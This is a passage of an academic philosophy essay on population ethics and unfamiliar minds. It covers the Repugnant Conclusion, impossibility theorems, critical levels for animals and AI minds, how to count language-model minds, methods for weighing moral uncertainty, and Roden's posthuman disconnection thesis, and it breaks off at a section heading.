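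The total view leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. His original version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Parfit first imagined those lives as containing nothing but muzak and potatoes, and later imagined animals with slight pleasures, such as lizards basking in the sun. Mogensen thinks humanity may already face a choice of this kind. Land vertebrates have declined in number by 28% on average over forty years, and if wild animals' lives are just worth living, human civilisation may be replacing a huge population of modest lives with a smaller one of better lives.

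The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because it ignores how many people exist. But in one of Parfit's cases, sadistic tyrants torment nearly everyone and would torment the next generation slightly less. Having children would raise the average, so the view implies that it would be better to have them.

The average view also makes familiar lives hard to assess. If *N* minds already exist with average welfare *a*, adding a mind at level *w* changes the average by (w − a)/(N + 1). This is an improvement only if *w* is greater than *a*. So if distant galaxies are full of unfamiliar minds with an average welfare of 200, on this view the birth of a human whose life is worth 100 makes the universe worse. Anyone who accepts the average view and cannot assess unfamiliar minds therefore cannot assess ordinary human births either. The same is true of the variable-value view when the existing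 population is large.

Someone might hope to avoid all this by holding that creating happy beings is neither good nor bad. John Broome found a difficulty with this idea, which Mogensen explains. Suppose that one human exists with welfare 5, and that we could add a successor with welfare 1. If the addition is neutral, the result is not worse. Moving both to welfare 4 must then be an improvement, since the same two beings exist, their total welfare is higher and they are equally well off. So the final outcome is not worse than the original, although the human has lost a unit and the only other change was supposed to be neutral. Adding new beings can cancel out gains in the same way, so in a future made up almost entirely of new beings, this neutrality could cancel most of the differences we wanted to judge.

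### Three populations

The table shows how each view values three populations on the same welfare scale. A contains 10 billion humans with a welfare of 100 each, B contains a trillion simple minds at 2 each, and C contains a single mind at a trillion. The table also shows how each view would value B if we had got the exchange rate for simple minds wrong and they were really at 6. For the variable-value view, the table uses g(n) = nK/(n + K) with K = 10 billion, which is close to *n* in small populations and never exceeds *K*.

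| View | A | B | C | B with minds at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Average | 100 | 2 | 1 trillion | 6 |
| Critical level of 5 | 950 billion | −3 trillion | 1 trillion minus 5 | 1 trillion |
| Variable-value | 500 billion | 20 billion | 1 trillion | 59 billion |

The total view ranks B first, with A and C tied for second. The average, variable-value and critical-level views all rank C first, A second and B last. With a critical level of 5, B is worse than having no minds at all. Tripling the exchange rate doesn't change the rankings on the average or variable-value view, but on the critical-level view it moves B from last place to first, five units ahead of C.

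An error of a factor of three would not be large, since the upper end of Rethink Priorities' interval for the welfare range of chickens is more than 400 times the lower end. On the total and critical-level views, an error about each mind's welfare is also multiplied by the number of minds. If we misjudge the welfare of each of B's minds by 0.1, a thousandth of the welfare of one of A's humans, we misjudge B by 100 billion units, which is as much welfare as a billion of those humans have.

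Large numbers often make estimates more reliable, because errors about individuals tend to cancel out. If our estimates for the simple minds were too high or too low at random, typically by 4 units, our total for B would be wrong by only about 4 million. But an exchange rate applies to the whole kind, so an error in it shifts every estimate in the same direction, and an error of 4 units per mind makes the total wrong by 4 trillion.

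Tripling the rate does not move the zero point. If we had put the zero point in the wrong place, and the simple minds were really at −1, the total view would rank B last instead of first and count it as worse than nothing. This mistake would be easy to make, because we cannot tell from a being's choices between gambles where its zero point lies.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

There may be a better view than these four, but the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems that severely limit what it could be like. For example, *The very repugnant conclusion* (Arrhenius 2003) shows that no population axiology can satisfy five conditions together. The table gives rough versions of these conditions and the comparisons each one requires when a population contains minds of different kinds.

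| Condition | Roughly what it requires | Comparisons between kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better | Who is better off |
| Dominance Addition | Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living does not make things worse | None, if each kind has a zero point |
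| Non-Elitism | Lowering one top life slightly can be worthwhile if it raises enough worse-off lives to nearly the same level | Who is better off, and what counts as slightly |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | A slight gain for one being does not outweigh the difference between very high and very low welfare for enough others | Small differences against large ones |
| Avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion | Some population with very high welfare is not worse than any mixture of many tormented lives and a vast number barely worth living | What counts as very high, barely positive or very bad |

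All the conditions except Dominance Addition assume that welfare levels can be compared across kinds of minds, but they do not require numbers like those in the three-population example. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, considers Arrhenius's theorems the most impressive of their type, partly because they assume less about measurement than earlier ones did.

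Someone who thinks humans and successors have no common scale can therefore deny that four of the conditions apply to mixed populations. She still faces the difficulty, because the proofs also apply to a world that contains only humans. Unfamiliar minds make the problem more pressing, since they may exist in numbers, or reach levels of welfare, that so far occur only in thought experiments.

Rejecting one controversial condition, Dominance Addition, would not be enough either. Arrhenius (2009), in *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, gets a similar result without it. One of the conditions he uses instead is, roughly, that there is some amount of misery such that adding it would always be at least as bad as adding any number of lives worth living. Pluralists also cannot assume that the theorems concern only people who value only welfare. Arrhenius (2000), in *An impossibility theorem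 for welfarist axiologies*, discusses how to extend an earlier theorem to theories that recognise other values.

Such arguments rely heavily on small steps. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* uses a condition called Quantity, which says that a large enough increase in numbers can make up for a small drop in welfare, and notes that this is less intuitive when the drop is large. But a long series of small drops adds up to a large one. We can start with 10 billion people at welfare level 100, move to more people at 99, then to still more at 98, and eventually reach an immense population at 1. Someone might say that the step from a human to a much simpler mind is never small, so no number of simple minds could make up for the loss of humans. That would block the conclusion that B is better than A, but not the conclusion that a much larger number of humans living on muzak and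 potatoes is better than A.

### A different critical level for each kind?

The Repugnant Conclusion gives us a reason to set a critical level well above zero. If the same level applies to every kind of mind, most animals' lives probably fall below it. Mogensen points out that the world would then be better without nearly all animals, even if they enjoy their lives.

The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson applied critical levels to animals in *Pigs and Guinea Pigs* (1992). They wanted a theory that counted both how well farm and laboratory animals live and how many exist, since eating less meat would mean fewer cattle. In a later book with Walter Bossert, they suggested a lower level for some species than for humans. They thought a positive level gives weight to the unity of a life over time. They would set the level at zero for a creature that exists only in the present, because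 its life lacks the unity that memory and planning give a human life.

On this proposal, the simple minds in B might have a critical level of zero even if the human level were 5. B would then be worth 2 trillion and would rank first on the critical-level view, even with the same exchange rate. The basker, which has no concept of a future, would presumably also have a level of zero. Posthumans who could recall every moment of a thousand-year life might have a higher level than ours. Adding a posthuman with a welfare of 8 could then make the world worse, even though adding a human with the same welfare would make it better.

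Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, prove that such proposals face a dilemma even if humans and animals share a welfare scale. If the animals' critical level is zero, any population of flourishing humans is worse than some vast population of animals whose lives are barely worth living. They call this the "animal repugnant conclusion", following Patrick Williamson. If the animals' level is above zero, the theory implies the "animal sadistic conclusion", in which a miserable human is better than any sufficiently large number of contented animals. For example, with a critical level of 5 for both kinds, one human in torment at −100 scores −105, while 36 contented animals at 2 score −108, so the world containing only the tormented human counts as better.

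Cato and Ishida would rather accept the sadistic result. They also argue that if critical levels differ, the human one should be lower. They imagine a species like H. G. Wells's Eloi, who resemble humans but have much weaker minds. If less able minds had a lower critical level, adding one of the Eloi would be better than adding a human with the same welfare, which they find implausible. It does seem odd to count a being's limitations in favour of creating it, but it also seems odd to say that a contented animal makes the world worse when an equally contented human would make it better.

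### How many minds are there?

If the critical level is 5, one life with a welfare of 10 is worth 5, while two lives with a welfare of 5 each are worth nothing. The theory is meant to favour the long, unified life, but its rankings therefore depend on where one life ends and another begins. Suppose we discover that C is a trillion closely connected minds with a welfare of 1 each. The total is still a trillion, but on the critical-level view C falls from almost a trillion to −4 trillion, below even B. C also comes last on the average view.

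On the total view, it does not matter how a given amount of welfare is divided among minds, but we still have to know how much welfare there is. Bostrom (2006) asks in *Quantity of experience* whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He defends the first answer, which he calls Duplication. On the alternative, Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would create no further pain. If the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere, so Unification would also imply that nobody can cause a new pain.

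Bostrom's example of the copied brain is convincing, but the infinite universe supports his case less than it may seem to. Even if Duplication is true, adding one more pain does not change an infinite total, so a total utilitarian would need more than Duplication to say that the additional pain makes such a universe worse.

Bostrom then considers how one mind could become two. He imagines someone inserting insulation down the middle of every wire and component in a computer that is running a conscious program. Once each half can work independently, there are two computers running the same program and, if Duplication is true, two streams of experience. If the insulation goes into a few parts at a time, fragments of the experience are duplicated first. But if it goes in everywhere at once and sometimes lets signals through, no part of the experience is duplicated before the rest. Bostrom argues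 that in such cases the number of experiences could be a fraction. A computer with unreliable parts might produce 0.85 of a mind, although the experience would feel no fainter than usual.

The same process in reverse merges minds. If someone removed the insulation and two identical happy minds became one, there would be half as much happiness, though nobody would feel a difference. A total hedonist who accepts Duplication must consider this a serious loss.

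Distinct minds that merge present another difficulty. Suppose that two minds each enjoy 8 units of welfare and then merge into a mind that enjoys 8 more. If we subtract a critical level of 5 for each life, the 24 units are worth 9 if we count three lives and 19 if we count one.

Recent work on artificial minds addresses what we should count. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss language models, which produce text token by token. A single conversation may pass through computers in New York, Texas and California, while one processor handles many conversations at once. The candidate mind might therefore be the model, one piece of hardware running it, or the model as it runs in a single conversation, which they call a virtual instance. It might also be a persona, a character with fairly stable values that the model adopts.

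Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance and two persona-based views have the best support. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for a lasting mind to exist, and that only single steps or pieces of hardware could plausibly be conscious. They reply that a model draws on stored results from its earlier processing as well as the written transcript. In one medium-sized model, the prediction that follows the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier positions.

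Theories of population do not settle whether a model is still the same mind if its persona changes completely during a conversation. One answer is that a single mind has changed its character, as most people would say of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. Another is that a second mind has replaced the first. If that second mind returns whenever the model adopts the same persona, it may be present in many conversations at once.

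To see how much this matters, imagine a model that runs on 10,000 processors and holds a million conversations. In each conversation, it processes a thousand tokens and switches once between the same two personas. Suppose this produces a total of 10 million units of welfare, spread evenly over whatever minds there are.

| What counts as one mind | Number of minds | Welfare of each | Value with a critical level of 5 |
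|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 10 million | 9,999,995 |
| A persona across all conversations | 2 | 5 million | 9,999,990 |
| A processor | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,950,000 |
| A conversation | 1 million | 10 | 5 million |
| A persona within one conversation | 2 million | 5 | 0 |
| The processing of one token | 1 billion | 0.01 | −4.99 billion |

The total view gives 10 million in every row, but on the critical-level view the same activity ranges from very good to disastrous.

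Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single, clearly correct way of counting. Other philosophers argue that the right way depends on the context. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, counts coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. That may be a good way to decide who should answer for an action, but welfare need not be divided the same way. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) counts systems that have observable features associated with moral patients, because these are easier to identify than moral patients themselves. An evaluator using the critical-level view could not simply adopt either count.

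Minds that run at different speeds cause a similar difficulty. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, asks whether the length of a pleasure should depend on the clock or on how long it seems to last. Suppose a mind lives for one calendar year, mildly content throughout, and runs a thousand times faster than ours. Suppose also that a year of mild contentment is worth 1 unit and the critical level is 5. Measured by clock time, the mind's life is worth 1 and makes the world worse by 4, but measured by felt time, it is worth 1,000 and makes the world better by 995.

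The economist Robin Hanson predicts an economy in which computer copies of human minds do most of the work, with many copies lasting only minutes or hours. Mogensen observes that this future looks like a moral catastrophe on a positive critical-level view, even if the copies enjoy their work, because such short lives would fall below the critical level. On the total view, the same future could be very good.

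### Variety, higher goods and imprecision

A pluralist may think all these views go wrong by treating welfare as a single quantity and lives as interchangeable. She might first say that variety has value, so identical lives add less and less. Suppose each new copy of a life adds half as much as the one before. A trillion identical lives at 2 would then be worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, a total of less than 4, and B would not be better than A.

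The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposes a similar principle for achievements. As Mogensen explains it, the first proof of a theorem or the first ascent of a mountain is the most valuable, and the value of repeating it falls towards zero. A civilisation that lasts long enough must run out of valuable new achievements unless the range of possible ones is large enough. Someone who accepts this principle has a special reason to welcome unfamiliar minds, because they might extend the range of possible achievements.

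A rule about copies must also deal with suffering. If repeated suffering counts for less too, torturing a trillion identical minds is hardly worse than torturing one, which is much the same result that made Unification implausible. If only repeated good lives count for less, a very small amount of suffering can outweigh an enormous amount of happiness. Suppose one in a million of B's minds has a slightly bad life at −2. These million lives total −2 million, while the happy ones total less than 4. The principle also makes a life less valuable if similar beings lived in another galaxy long ago. And to apply it, we have to know how alike the minds are, but a trillion successors with very different inner lives might look the same to someone who lacks the concepts to tell them apart.

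Another amendment is to let some *higher goods* outweigh any number of lower ones. Mogensen describes a version of the total view that gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as scientific understanding and one for lower pleasures. We add up each score separately and compare populations by their higher goods first, using lower pleasures only to break ties. If the simple minds in B have no higher goods and the humans in A have some, A is better however many simple minds B contains and whatever exchange rate we use for their pleasures.

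However, numbers matter again if the simple minds have even a trace of the higher goods. If each human in A has 10 units of them, A has 100 billion in total. B has a larger total if each of its minds has slightly more than 0.1 units, and this is the kind of small difference we are worst at measuring.

If agony affects only the lower score, the view also implies that one life with a little scientific understanding could make up for a trillion lives of agony. Mogensen mentions a milder use of the idea, in which the best human lives outweigh any number of lives that are only slightly bad, perhaps including those of some farmed chickens. This is easier to accept, but it needs a separate rule to prevent higher goods from outweighing extreme suffering.

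Unfamiliar minds might have a good that ranks above even human understanding and friendship. If the successors had it and humans did not, human understanding and friendship would only break ties, as the lizards' pleasures do in the version above. An evaluator who does not know whether such a good exists cannot tell whether humans are at the top of the order or near the bottom. Cato and Ishida consider ranking humans first because of their species, which avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion about animals. They acknowledge that critics could call this speciesist. The successors could also adopt the same rule with themselves at the top.

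Parfit's late proposal relied on *imprecision*. He thought very different lives are often only roughly comparable, so one population can be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as another. This weakens the argument that moves from excellent lives to barely good ones in small steps. The last population would have to be better than the first if every step were an improvement, but not if some steps are only "not worse", because "not worse than" does not carry over from one step to the next. The drawback, as with Sen's rule for incomplete rankings, is that a series of acceptable steps can end with a worse population than it began with.

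Imprecision can protect a judgement from errors of comparison. Suppose we call one kind's population better than another's only if its total welfare is more than ten times as large. Then B, with a total of 2 trillion, is not better than A, with a total of 1 trillion, and wouldn't be even at 6 trillion. But ten trillion simple minds with a welfare of 2 each would total 20 trillion and be better than A, so a fixed margin only makes the Repugnant Conclusion require larger numbers. A margin that no number of minds could exceed would rule the conclusion out, but if we also applied it to the successors, their future could never be better than the human one, no matter how many of them were thriving.

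## How should rival theories of value be weighed against each other?

Someone may find good arguments for both the total view and the critical-level view and be unable to choose between them. She can still compare population A, the 10 billion humans at a welfare of 100, with population B, the trillion simple minds at 2. She averages each population's value across the two views, weighting each view by her credence, or how likely she thinks it is to be true. With a critical level of 5 and equal credence in the two views, A is worth 975 billion on average and B is worth −500 billion. If she is 90% confident in the total view, A is worth 995 billion and B is worth more, at 1.5 trillion.

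One method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports choosing it. This means averaging each option's choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by how likely each theory is to be true, and choosing the option with the highest average. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) argues that people should use this method whenever they can, which isn't always, because averaging requires a common scale. The total and critical-level views have one, since both imply that giving an existing mind one more unit of welfare adds one unit of value, but hedonism and desire theory may not.

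Suppose a hedonist values the human future at 60 and a galaxy of planners at 0, while a desire theorist values them at 60 and 100. If we give each theory equal credence, the human future averages 60 and the planners 50. But value functions, like utilities, have no natural unit, so the desire theorist could equally have written 600 and 1,000. The averages would then be 330 and 500, and the planners would rank higher. MacAskill and colleagues therefore hold that the right method depends on whether the theories only rank options, measure the differences between them, or measure those differences on a shared scale.

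Even when theories share a common scale, one that assigns enormous stakes can control the result. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) call this problem fanaticism. They give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. This theory could dominate the decisions of someone who thinks it is almost certainly false. Fanaticism is especially troubling for unfamiliar minds, because there is no obvious limit to how much value a theory can assign to a good that nobody has experienced. Theories that make most options incomparable cause the opposite problem, since on one way of understanding averages, giving such a theory any credence makes every option incomparable with every other.

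### How many futures are nearly the best?

An evaluator may be unsure whether value has a ceiling. A value function is bounded above if no possible future can exceed some fixed amount of value, and unbounded above otherwise. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this distinction to ask how many futures come close to a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a theory "fussy" if it counts very few likely futures as even half as good as that, and "easygoing" if it counts many.

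One test case is "common-sense utopia", a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live in our solar system. They are wonderfully happy, free and at peace, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little. If value is unbounded and grows in proportion to resources, this future is almost worthless compared with the best one, which would fill billions of galaxies with whatever produces the most value. On this view, a 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be far better than guaranteed common-sense utopia.

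That seems absurd, which is a reason to think value is bounded. But as we saw, a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would change little in practice, so an easygoing theory must set a low ceiling on humanity's *own* contribution. It must also combine good and bad things in a particular way.

A simple formula shows why. Let one unit of good be the amount in common-sense utopia, and let *x* units of good be worth *x*/(*x* + 1). Common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5, and no amount of good is worth more than 1. Let *x* units of bad be worth −*x*/(*x* + 1). About 10²² stars are within reach, according to the full text of the essay from Forethought, a research organisation. Suppose a civilisation creates a common-sense utopia around all but one of them, and makes the remaining star system as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. If we value the goods and bads separately and then add the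 results, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads −0.5, so the one bad system reduces the total from almost 1 to just under 0.5.

If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the formula, the same civilisation is worth almost 1. Theories that subtract first are the only easygoing kind that Moorhouse and MacAskill find, and they think these theories have serious faults. For example, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness to balance them is worth 0. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises its value to 0.5, although almost nothing has changed. Theories with a ceiling on humanity's contribution can also favour an act even when the alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value for the universe as a whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible theories are fussy, whether or not they are bounded.

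Someone could find these faults easier to accept than the claim about the 0.001% chance. She could then say that some human futures are nearly as good as any future could be, even without knowing what unfamiliar minds might achieve.

### Three views and two gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is unsure which kind of theory is right and gives equal credence to three utilitarian views. The first sets no limits on value, the second limits it both above and below, and the third limits it only above, so bad futures can get worse without end.

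| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

She must choose between a safe option and an ambitious one. The safe option has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

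The table scales every view so that the gap between extinction and the best future equals 1. The safe option is then worth 0.05 on the unbounded view and 0.77 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.53. The ambitious option is worth 0.6 on each of the first two views but −999.3 on the last, for an average of about −333.

She could instead make the gap between the worst future and extinction equal to 1 on every view by dividing all the numbers in the last column by 10,000. This does not change how that view ranks any options or gambles. But the safe option now averages 0.27 and the ambitious one 0.37. The ranking has flipped even though the options, the views and her credences are the same, which is the two-envelopes problem again, applied to theories instead of minds.

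These averages are calculated from the table, and Moorhouse and MacAskill do not report them. They reject both scales because the value of the best and worst futures depends on how much of the universe people can affect. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that this region is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, that made the best feasible future over a billion times better. If the value of that future is always set to 1, everything familiar must fall to less than a billionth of its former value on this view. The view would then lose nearly all its influence over ordinary choices because the universe turned out to be bigger, which is absurd.

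Discovering a new kind of mind would have the same effect. If a hedonist learned that some mind could feel pleasures a thousand times better than any she had considered, fixing the value of the best future at 1 could make hedonism count for a thousandth as much as before in decisions about human beings.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find two other methods more plausible. One, *variance normalisation*, scales the theories so that the values they assign to possible futures have the same spread, which stops any theory from having higher stakes than the others in general. They calculate that this method makes the two options about equally attractive, with the safe one slightly ahead. But it requires a probability for each possible future and a value for that future on each theory, and someone evaluating unfamiliar minds lacks much of this information.

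The other method compares views in pairs, using what they agree on. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above seem to agree about how bad bad things are, so both should put the worst future at −10,000. The two bounded views agree about good futures, so both should put the best at 1. On the unbounded view, the best future is as good as the worst is bad, so it must be worth 10,000. With these numbers, the safe option averages about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667, which fits Moorhouse and MacAskill's finding that this method strongly favours the ambitious option. But the method works only where theories overlap, and nobody can say where a theory about an inconceivable good overlaps with hedonism.

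Under both methods, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that unbounded views should have the most influence on choices between options that are all better than extinction. They don't press this conclusion, and they mention a way to resist it. Before knowing what the universe was like, someone with an unbounded view would most want influence in universes where she could create far more value than anyone can in ours. To get it, she might have to give up most of her influence in our universe.

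### Doing without a common scale

Other methods don't need a common scale. Newberry and Ord illustrate them with the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie, her favourite. She has 30% credence that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, which favours linguine with clams, and 10% credence that clams also count, which favours lentil curry. Her remaining 20% is in a theory that forbids only pork.

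If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pie. The main objection to this approach is that it depends on how we count theories. Someone might have 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions. They would then follow egoism, even if all ten versions of utilitarianism condemned what it recommended. Kira could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50%. But that ignores how much is at stake. The linguine is only slightly nicer for Kira than the curry, but clams are killed for it, and they may matter morally.

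Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, though he called this a metaphor and not literally correct. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make deals with small minorities. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so there is no risk of choosing something almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would probably settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

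The main objection to a parliament is that its majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of the delegates rank the human future first, the successor future second and an empty world last. Another third prefer the successor future, then the empty world, then the human future. The rest prefer the empty world, then the human future, then the successor future. In separate votes, two-thirds prefer the human future to the successor future, two-thirds prefer the successor future to the empty world, and two-thirds prefer the empty world to the human future. Delegates could avoid such problems by settling every decision of a lifetime in a single deal, but nobody could work out what that deal would be.

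Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the parliament with a formula. For two theories, it selects the option with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's values on the two theories, p₁ and p₂ are the credences, and d₁ and d₂ are the values of the *disagreement point*, the result if bargaining fails. Suppose hedonism and desire theory have equal credence and the disagreement point is worth 0 on both. A galaxy of baskers is worth 10 to the hedonist and 1 to the desire theorist, so it scores about 3.2. A galaxy of planners is worth 0 to the hedonist and 10 to the desire theorist, so it scores 0. A galaxy of minds that enjoy their long projects is worth 8 to both, so it scores 8. If we multiply all the desire theorist's numbers by ten, each score is multiplied by about 3.2 and the ranking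 stays the same.

However, theories do not actually bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. That outcome, the disagreement point, has to be chosen, and the choice can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also show that the result depends on how decisions are grouped. In their example, Jenny is torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give a million dollars either to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. If she considers the choices separately, the formula recommends tossing a coin for each. If she considers them together, it can favour letting the two die and giving the money to reducing extinction risk. This combination follows common-sense morality on killing and total utilitarianism on the donation, which are the choices where each theory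 has more at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge bargaining inferior to at least one version of averaging.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a variant that gives each theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it. Under all these methods, a theory that nobody has formulated gets no delegates or resources.

### Will later societies settle the question?

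Leaving the weighing to later generations, who will know more, may not resolve the disagreement. In a sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will both come to hold the correct view of value and care enough to act on it. People today agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. A society with advanced technology could pursue ultimate goals more directly, and a life designed for the most pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy the most preferences. People who want similar things now may therefore want very different things later, and they might diverge even further if they could redesign their own minds.

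If realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as very strange. They might accept it without being moved by it, or avoid learning it in case it did move them. If antirealism is true, nothing guarantees that people who reflect carefully will reach the same view. Even two hedonists would still need to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that includes many nobody has ever had.

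Moorhouse and MacAskill find it unlikely that, after reflection, humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or artificial minds. If only a very narrow range of futures is nearly the best, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same part of it. Something about the world would have to lead them there, such as very strong arguments or the nature of good experiences, and that might lead other kinds of mind there too. So broad agreement across kinds of mind, or very little agreement even among humans, is more likely than agreement among humans alone. This reasoning is weaker if the correct theory is easygoing, since rough agreement might then be enough.

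### Trading between values

People who disagree about value can still trade. In one of the essay's examples, most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority take the Milky Way and the minority take all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also create "hybrid goods". If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, a society of blissful and wise beings could satisfy both.

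Such trades are harder when value grows in proportion to resources on both views, because each group then wants every galaxy for its own purpose. Similar values may not help, since two people who agree that worship matters most cannot compromise if they worship different gods. Trade also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat animals, and carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value. If only a few people hold power, the correct view may have no supporters among them.

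The prospect of trade still made MacAskill more optimistic. He once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5–10%.

But a trade protects only what at least one of the traders cares about. Many groups that suffered injustice won better treatment by protesting and organising, which chickens cannot do. People could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it, though it might still be wrong. And people who never exist cannot object that nobody created them. Someone else would have to bargain on their behalf, and would need something to offer in return.

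Goods beyond human experience may have no supporters. Forethought suggests that the best experiences may be so alien that most people could not have them and remain themselves, just as a bat could not understand human experience without ceasing to be a bat. Self-interest would then not lead people to create these experiences, because they could create them only for others. Nobody can ask for a good that nobody has conceived of. Advanced AI systems might introduce arguments for such goods that no human would have thought of, but people might not be persuaded. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

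## Can one choose rationally among futures one cannot describe?

Both averaging theories and bargaining between them require a list of outcomes to evaluate. People whose technology might one day produce posthumans may have no such list, but they still have to decide what to build.

### The posthuman impasse

*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) describes a "posthuman impasse" facing people whose actions might lead to posthuman futures. Some of these futures could be wonderful, while others could quickly kill every human being, so these people seem to have a duty to assess them, which Roden calls *accounting* for posthumans. But if posthumans differ from us as much as we differ from other primates, we may be unable to assess their lives fairly. We could instead consider only what our technology will do to humans and their modestly enhanced relatives. Roden calls this *discounting* posthumans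 and considers it irresponsible because it ignores what may be the largest effect of our actions.

Roden's example is from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. Software agents run an economy that matches supply and demand too fast for anyone with a personal consciousness to follow, and they grind up inhabited planets for more productive uses. A novelist can stipulate that this is dreadful, but Roden thinks people who met such a system in reality could not assume that a world of posthumans without humans was worse than a world of humans without posthumans.

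The impasse would be easier to escape if humans had an essence, a set of properties that no human could lack. We could then judge each kind of posthuman by which of those properties it had lost. If being human required the capacity for autonomous choice, for example, we could count a posthuman's lack of that capacity as a clear loss. Roden rejects essences because they seem to play no part in scientific explanations of how living things and societies arise.

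Roden instead defines posthumans by their independence. Human beings depend on languages, institutions and machines, which in turn depend on human beings. Roden calls this whole network, which also includes pets and toothbrushes, the "Wide Human". Its "wide descendants" are whatever it produces by technical means, including artificial minds, and whatever those descendants produce. According to the disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if either technical changes have taken it out of the network, so that it can function and reproduce on its own, or it descends from such a being.

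This definition leaves open what posthumans would be like and whether they would be better than us. Roden imagines minds that share a rich, wordless medium of thought and stop using language. They might lose the ability to hold beliefs that can be put into sentences, and gain an ability we have no concept for.

### Could anyone understand them?

Roden nevertheless thinks that no being is uninterpretable to humans *in principle*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

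1. A being that was uninterpretable in principle would be one that humans could not understand under any conditions.
2. That could be true only if the inability to understand it were a necessary part of human nature.
3. Humans have no essence, so no such inability is a necessary part of their nature.
4. There is therefore no fixed class of beings that humans could never understand.

He accepts that humans might in fact fail to understand posthumans. But the technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens, such as minds that could think both in sentences and in the wordless medium.

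This argument does not show enough for someone trying to assess the future. If a person could understand the successors only after engineers had rebuilt her mind, whoever then understood them might not share our concerns. Roden draws a similar distinction in an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*. He says Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes of thought implies at most that posthumans would be interpretable, not that *we* could interpret them.

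Roden's later paper, *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), describes a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own body without losing the ability to make more. Suppose that mental states depend on physical states but nobody can infer one from the other. The agent could never predict what it would believe or want after its next change, so the concepts of belief and desire would be useless to it. Humans use those concepts to make sense of one another, and might find nothing in the agent to apply them to. Roden calls hyperplasticity an ideal limit that may be impossible in a world like ours. If it is possible, the agent would be a serious problem for his earlier optimism about interpretation.

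Roden doubts that we could predict what posthumans would be like, even if we could eventually understand them. He expects disconnection to be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody could infer the result from the starting conditions and we could learn it only by letting the process run. We could therefore assess posthumans only once they existed. Since we have an interest in assessing them, Roden concludes that we have an interest in helping to create them or in becoming posthuman ourselves. The preferred option in the earlier abstract is becoming posthuman, because people who did so might be able to shape posthuman life instead of just watching it emerge.

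### Precaution and steps that cannot be undone

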